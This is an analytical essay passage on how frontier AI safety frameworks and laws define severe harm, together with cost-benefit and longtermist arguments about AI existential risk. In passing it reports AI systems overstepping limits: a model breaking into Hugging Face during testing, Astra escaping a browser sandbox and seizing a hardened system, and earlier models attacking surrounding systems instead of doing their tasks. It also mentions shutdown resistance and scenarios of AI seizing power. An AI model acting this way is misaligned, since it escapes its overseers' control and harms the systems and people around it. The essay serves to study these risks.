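The measurability criterion can keep even a risk as grave as nuclear weapons out of OpenAI's Tracked Categories. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories. The company studies the capabilities in this group but has not set High and Critical thresholds for them. It explained that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information, and that fissile material is hard to obtain. The Research Categories also include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

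### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Tracked Categories in the same update, saying that its risks do not meet the definition of severe harm or the criteria for inclusion, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. The company now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

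Whether that reasoning is right depends on what counts as severe. If AI-run accounts swing a close election, the effect is immediate and few countries would hold the vote again, so the harm could well meet the last criterion. But it involves no deaths and no obvious sum of money, and a definition based only on casualties and dollars leaves out societal harm unless someone can convert it into one or the other.

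OpenAI returned to manipulation because the EU's Code of Practice lists it among the four risks that signatories must always assess. The Frontier Governance Framework covers election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and publishes tiers only for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

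This argument has some merit. In the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a chatbot's influence depended heavily on whether people entered a political debate with it, something a test before release cannot predict. Monitoring can also reveal that one customer is running thousands of accounts. However, it may do so only after the election, and a company can't monitor people who run a copied or openly available model on their own computers. Without a tier, OpenAI also has no published threshold at which the risk of manipulation would keep a model off the market.

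Google DeepMind, by contrast, included manipulation in its main safety framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The company told Axios that it had developed tests for this ability, including studies with human participants. Because beliefs can change without anyone dying, this definition can at least cover harm to a society.

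### What Google DeepMind counts as severe

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, dates from 17 April 2026 and addresses "severe risks" from the high-impact capabilities of frontier models. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, which version 3.0 defined as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". The company sets them by analysing the main foreseeable paths to such harm. In Google DeepMind (2025), a post updated in April 2026, the company added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

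Google DeepMind's definition of a Critical Capability Level does not specify a number of deaths or dollars. Two employees could therefore agree that a model might help someone kill 800 people and disagree about whether the framework's strictest rules apply. Leaving out the number avoids false precision and lets the company treat a stolen election as severe, but it also gives the company more discretion. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new thresholds but finds the governance section thin, and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

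### Anthropic's plain meaning

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning: the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic declines to adopt any legal definition and deals with SB 53's figures in separate compliance documents. Like OpenAI, it therefore has one standard for regulators and another for the risks it considers most important.

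Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so an engineered outbreak that killed 50,000 might fall short, although that death toll would be a thousand times California's threshold and far above OpenAI's. The gap matters less than it seems because a separate threshold covers known weapons. That threshold refers to "catastrophic damages" without the comparison to COVID-19, and Anthropic already applies safeguards for it.

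### One company's risk or everyone's

The larger change in Anthropic's policy is in whose risk the company tries to limit. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite, dropped that commitment. Later updates keep the new structure and mostly change procedures and the wording of individual thresholds.

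The policy now has two lists of safeguards. The first is what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors. The second is what it thinks every developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. It argues that society is exposed to the combined risk from all developers, so a careful company that pauses while others continue could leave the world less safe.

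A numerical example shows when this could be true. Suppose one careful developer adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a global catastrophe, and four careless ones add 10 in 10,000 each. The total is about 41 in 10,000. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to 40, provided nothing else changes. But suppose the others have been copying its safety methods, and each would add 11 in 10,000 without them. The total would then rise to 44, so the pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

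The conclusion depends on how much a pause would change the other developers' risk. In this example, pausing makes things worse only if it raises each competitor's risk by more than 0.25 in 10,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the company making the estimate would lose revenue by pausing. The careless developers could use the same argument, because each can claim that its research helps the rest. If all five reason this way, none pauses and the total risk remains 41 in 10,000, although a joint pause would reduce it to zero.

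Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and recommends that third parties, probably governments, decide which developers must show that their systems are safe. Its policy also limits the argument. The company must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If a comparison with competitors is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model as long as necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. These rules make the reasoning easier to check, but they don't set a level of risk that the company would refuse to exceed in a race.

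OpenAI has a narrower version of the same idea. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

British nuclear regulation works differently. Its limits apply to each plant, so an operator can't excuse a dangerous reactor by pointing out that a neighbouring one is worse. But closing one plant doesn't make other reactors more dangerous, whereas Anthropic fears that if one AI developer stopped, the others would become more dangerous.

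### Dollars per death

A definition that gives one figure for deaths and another for damage seems to imply a price for a life. Dividing the damage by the deaths gives the following ratios.

| Text | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, the final RAISE Act and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
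| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, lowest reading | 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No figure | No figure | None |

None of these texts sets a value on a life. Each gives a damage figure as an alternative to a number of deaths, without equating the two. Treating them as equivalent would also imply that the two state laws value a serious injury as highly as a death. New York doubled the ratio of damage to victims when it reduced the number of victims in the RAISE Act from 100 to 50 and left the damage figure at $1 billion. That change brought smaller attacks under the law but did not double the value of a life.

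OpenAI's ratio could be anywhere from $11 million to $900 million, because "thousands" could mean anything from 1,000 to 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" anything from $100 billion to $900 billion. An operator can use a real valuation, such as the £1.65 million in HSE's guidance, to decide how much to spend to prevent one expected death. Nobody uses the figures in the table that way.

The ratios affect which harms reach a threshold first. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are 20 times the legal figures for deaths but 100 times for money. A cyberattack that causes $50 billion in losses and kills nobody would reach 50 times California's financial threshold but only half of OpenAI's. This difference matters for cyberattacks because they often do more financial than physical damage.

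### How OpenAI assessed Astra

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, for the first time, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts from severe harm and describes how a model could cause it. For example, one person with a sufficiently capable model might hack military or industrial systems. OpenAI then turns this scenario into an ability it can test. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

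On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A different OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

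The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company stopped reinforcement learning, one type of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run but continued with smaller ones. New monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%.

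On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, the company also tested it on 20 newer ones, and Astra found and used two zero-days during that test. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

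The safeguards had to address both criminals who might use Astra and harmful actions that the model might take on its own.

| Test | Earlier model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model later in September, initially limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The safeguards may also mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

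A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but it would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, such as classifiers that look for misuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. It did not publish an estimate of the risk that remained after all of them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reduction was large enough.

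The definition of severe harm didn't affect the finding that Astra was Critical, because the newer document's top cyber tier has the same wording. But the definition could affect the decision to release the model. Safeguards that reliably prevented an attack on a national power grid might still let through the attack on 30 hospitals. Those safeguards could count as sufficient under the Preparedness Framework, because 60 deaths and $2 billion in damage don't meet its definition of severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework would require the company to reduce the risk of the same attack to an acceptable level.

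OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it assessed Astra against the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, reports that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI improvised many of its safeguards within a few weeks, which suggests that naming a threshold in advance is much easier than preparing for a model to reach it.

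### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their magnitude. The Astra case supports this reasoning, because pausing training and monitoring a model's every step are expensive, and no company would do either for every product fault that might injure someone. If minor harms triggered the same measures, staff would probably come to treat a halt as routine and look for ways around it. Focusing on a few extreme scenarios also gives testers something definite to look for.

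The companies say these frameworks are only part of their safety work. Anthropic cites its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and OpenAI writes that its other safeguards cover many harms below its framework's threshold. A model that encourages suicide can therefore still be unacceptable to them, even though no single conversation could kill thousands of people.

A high bar for severe harm determines which harms can stop a release. OpenAI's framework commits the company to withholding a model with dangerous biological abilities until safeguards are in place. It contains no such commitment for a chatbot that contributes to 500 separate deaths a year, or to any other number of separate deaths. Staff who work to prevent such deaths may be as capable and sincere as those who work on biological risks, but they have no published threshold to cite when a colleague wants to release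 the product on schedule.

A high threshold for severe harm can also delay learning from smaller incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or $100 billion in damage, yet it led the company to change how it trains and monitors its models. OpenAI would have missed this warning if it had studied only events that met its definition of severe harm.

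The high bar is justified for decisions to halt development, where false alarms are damaging, but it is harder to justify for deciding which harms to measure. OpenAI could keep its five criteria for Tracked Categories and still publish yearly estimates of the deaths, frauds and influence campaigns in which its models played a part, along with the level of harm at which it would withdraw or change a product.

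## Risks to humanity counted over people now alive

Anthropic's policy puts existential threats among the worst possible harms, and arguments about such threats often depend on the value of future lives. Even if an assessor counts only people now alive, human extinction would be an enormous harm, because it would kill about 8 billion people. But AI might also bring those people longer lives and higher incomes, and when only they are counted, those gains can justify large risks.

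### What a small cut in the risk is worth

Cost-benefit analysis expresses the good and bad effects of a policy in money and compares the totals. To include deaths, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower that risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses this value for 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024.

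A programme that cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save 34,000 expected lives among 340 million Americans. At $14.2 million per life, that benefit is worth about $483 billion. The United States could justify spending that much on the programme without counting benefits to foreigners or people not yet born. Agencies give later benefits less weight, so if the reduction came only after ten years, its value would fall to $359 billion at a yearly discount rate of 3%, or $245 billion at 7%.

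Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a package of actual measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They base its probability mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

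The package includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They use cautious figures for everything else.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9, since at least 5 billion of under 9 billion people would die | 0.055 points |
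| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each, the low end of the official range for 2021 | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit comes after ten years, at 7% | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

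The weakest step is the estimate that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast number of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. At a cost of $400 billion, the package breaks even at 0.062 points, so an assessor who halved the estimate and kept Shulman and Thornley's other cautious figures would reject it. The case for the AI spending is stronger. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. On the same figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

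An assessor who counts deaths among people now alive will also give nuclear war much more attention than one who counts only existential catastrophes. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century but only a 1-in-1,000 chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential. On his estimates, a full-scale nuclear war is half as likely as an AI catastrophe, but a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's potential is only a hundredth as likely.

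The method gives little support to refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild, because they would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would spend only as much on them as citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year. They accept this limit because voters would reject a government that imposed extreme sacrifices on them for tiny reductions in risk. A national calculation also excludes some measures that would be worthwhile for the world. A programme that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the cautious test for the United States, but it could pass if several countries shared the bill.

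In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. If a life is valued at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

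### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

Paying for safety research costs money but need not delay anything. Stopping or slowing AI would also cost people whatever benefits it would have brought them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction those benefits could justify. His model measures a person's well-being in a year by a utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

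Here c is yearly consumption, with today's American average set to 1. Being dead has a utility of 0. The number γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, because Americans consume about $40,000 a year and a year of life is usually valued at about $250,000.

When γ is 2, ū must be 7, so the function is 7 − 1/c. Utility today is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and even infinite consumption cannot raise it above 7, so nobody with these preferences should accept more than a 1-in-7 chance of death for unlimited wealth. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the last term and utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk.

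Jones then supposes that adopting advanced AI carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite at once. AI might also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
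|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of 7.1% rather than the full 1 in 7, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain. Longer life matters far more than wealth, since it adds what extinction takes away. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of 1% mortality, so halving the death rate raises the discounted length of a life from 1/0.02 = 50 years to 1/0.015 = 67. That alone would justify a risk of about 25%.

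His formula adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. But it gives the same cut-offs for one living person who discounts the future by 1% a year and faces these death rates. These cut-offs are far looser than the safety limits in earlier sections. A 4.9% risk equals about 490 years of exposure at the British upper limit for a member of the public.

The results are also very sensitive to the inputs. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. With γ at 1, it is best to use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a 1-in-3 chance of ending humanity. With γ at 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start at either value of γ. Jones describes the two yearly risks as made up and offers the model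 as a way to see what the answer depends on.

One commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that the paper omits the real arguments against extinction and so overvalues risky options. Jones partly concedes this. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lower the cut-offs.

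### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026) goes further than Jones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, if all that counts is how long and how well they live. For this purpose he adopts a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone now alive will eventually die.

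He assumes people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

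These limits compare launching now with never launching. A third option is to launch later, after safety research has had time to reduce the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delay that maximises life expectancy for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
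| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, people should wait to launch until the risk of killing everyone has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), unless it is already lower. Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives 18.6%, so the best policy in the model is to launch at a nearly 1-in-5 risk. At that point, another year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but roughly 2% of people would die in the meantime and lose their chance of a very long life.

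That figure depends on a simplification that overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people another 40 years on average but would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. By his own count, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the population. At that rate, the formula favours waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right figure on his other assumptions is probably between 6% and the original figure.

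In Bostrom's model, when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting the future by 3% lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay shortens to 6.7 years, and adding moderate risk aversion raises it to 8.4. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours building it quickly and then being ready to pause for months or a few years. He warns that a pause could move the work into secret or military programmes or turn into a permanent ban, and he does not recommend any particular policy.

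People now alive have different interests in when advanced AI is launched. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Jones's model has a similar implication for the poor, because extra consumption is worth more to them. An assessment that treats everyone alive as one unit has to average these groups' interests, and Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch.

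Adding up expected years also ignores how the years are distributed. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can represent the share of humanity that dies, as well as the chance that everyone does. By the simplest test, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would therefore be an improvement if the surviving 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. It would also satisfy Frick's test of each person's prospects, as long as nobody knew who would survive. Bostrom doesn't propose such a launch, and few people would accept it, but the example shows that life expectancy alone is not enough to decide how much risk to impose on others.

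In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as healthy years for themselves. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours speed. He also argued that governments act much more for current citizens than for all the people who might ever live. That is true, but it doesn't answer the whole objection, because people alive now can want humanity to continue, and a count of life-years leaves that preference out.

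Other commenters raised possibilities that the model omits. One is that AI might leave many people in servitude they cannot escape, which could be worse than death. Another is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that such progress would make a longer wait optimal. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the call for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65.

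Bostrom's conclusion that an early launch makes sense even at high risk is much less secure than the case for spending on safety, because it holds only if superintelligence would greatly extend life and nothing else could do so soon. Spending on safety is worthwhile whether AI would add 1,360 years to people's lives, 20 years, or none.

### Losing control without mass death

In all these calculations, humanity suffers harm only when people die or lose income. Grey and Segerie also count permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control over its own affairs, as an existential risk even if nobody is killed. People might still be healthy and rich, and in that case the outcome would score close to the maximum under Jones's formula.

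The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance and economic disruption. These wear down society's ability to recover until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

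Suppose a society is initially certain to recover from a major crisis, but each of 100 uses of AI reduces its chance of recovery by 1%. Each use would pass a test that allowed a 5% reduction, but together they would lower the chance of recovery to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Assessors who look at one system at a time could approve all 100, much as they could if they measured only the risk that each new model adds.

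*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control even if no AI system rebelled. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the work, they need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has to worry about a general strike, but it could ignore one if most of its revenue came from AI companies and machines did the policing. The paper compares this to states that depend on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

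Changes in one area would speed up changes in others. Companies that earned more from AI could pay for more political influence, and AI-made media could make people more willing to leave decisions to machines. Any company or country that kept humans in charge might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

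One reply is that people could keep control through ownership and law. Citizens could hold shares in AI companies, vote for high taxes on them and use AI advisers that act in their interests. These would help, but property and votes count only while a government respects them, and the argument is that governments would have less reason to. Countries can also limit competition. They have banned child labour even though it was cheap, and they could reserve certain decisions for humans. Such rules would be harder to maintain between rival states that each feared the other was cheating.

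The claim that the loss of power would be permanent has the least support. Many groups without power have later won it, but often by refusing to work or fight, and AI would make such refusals less effective. History is therefore only modest evidence either way.

It is also unclear whether people who live comfortably after handing decisions to AI would be harmed at all. Some might lose their sense of purpose, which Grey and Segerie call ikigai risk, after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. Others might be glad to have fewer decisions to make. No individual would lose much influence, since one person among 8 billion has almost none now. As with a rigged election, the loss is to something people share, here the ability to change course together. Handing decisions to AI need not damage that ability as long as people can take them back.

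This gives assessors something to check without estimating deaths. For instance, before a tax office hands its decisions to an AI system, it could show that its staff can still run the service for a month without the system. It could repeat the exercise every year, because staff who know how to do the work will gradually leave.

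## Counting future generations

In 1984, Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's population with one that kills everyone. An assessor who counts only people now alive would find the two almost equally bad, since at today's population the first would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second 8 billion. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. If those lives count, a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could be worth more than saving millions of people now.

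### The longtermist argument

Bostrom and Ord have both defended versions of this argument. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, work it out in most detail. In its simplest form it has four premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
2. A life counts equally whenever it takes place, and a future with more good lives is better.
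3. People today can slightly reduce the risk of human extinction.
4. The value of a chance of some benefit is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability.

A small cut in extinction risk can therefore outweigh very large benefits to people alive now. For the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill rely on scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), which cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have lived so far.

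| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The top row assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, about as long as other mammal species, with 10 billion lives in each century. That alone gives 100 trillion future lives, a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. The other rows assume that people settle space, or that conscious AI systems exist and matter as much as humans do.

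Nobody knows how likely these scenarios are, but the ones with the most people dominate any average. A 1-in-10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, so the top row has almost no effect on the total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and also test two much lower estimates. They compare several ways to spend $100 with spending it on malaria nets, which save about one life per $4,000.

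| $100 spent on | Lives saved if the future holds 10¹⁴ | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

For AI, they assume that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, so $100 would lower it by 1 in a trillion. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, $100 would save 100 lives in expectation.

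On the lowest estimate, only AI safety does better than the nets, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard data support their figures. But the AI figure would have to be 4,000 times too high for the nets to do equally well.

### Thorstad's reply

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad grants longtermists their moral premises but questions how long humanity's future is likely to be. Many longtermists think that extinction is a serious danger, and Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. A species that faced that risk every century would not last a million years.

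Suppose that each century of human existence has value v, and that each carries the same risk r of humanity dying out before it produces that value. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

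Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century's value, v, and everything expected after it, v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth removes 2 percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.1v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 2%, the same cut removes only 0.2 points but protects a future worth 50 centuries, so the gain is still 0.1v. Removing this century's risk entirely would gain only v.

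The higher the risk, the less a programme that removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005v if it is 20%. In this model, with 10 billion lives a century and a constant 20% risk, surviving this century secures 50 billion expected lives instead of 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's $100 of AI safety spending would then save 0.05 lives instead of 100. That is still twice as many as malaria nets would save for the same money, but a modest error in either figure could reverse the ranking.

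Thorstad also tries assumptions that favour longtermists. If the value of each century grows in proportion to how far away it is, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If it grows with the square of that distance, the cut is worth 4.5v. Reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century, which no known policy could do, is worth 0.56v.

### Whether the risk will fall

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. Nearly all the value of a cut now comes from the better chance of reaching the safe period, which is worth:

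f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

Adding the small gain within the dangerous period gives these values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares the situation to that of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for one weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, survival is hopeless, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

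Defenders give several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that such changes would be too small. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care equally about everyone, it would value human survival at most twenty times as much as before.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible society spends more and more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the dangers of engineered pathogens and advanced AI come from new technology. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country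 would rather leave the expense to others.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but Ord estimates the combined risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop an AI system that had taken control of Earth. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by managing the other risks.

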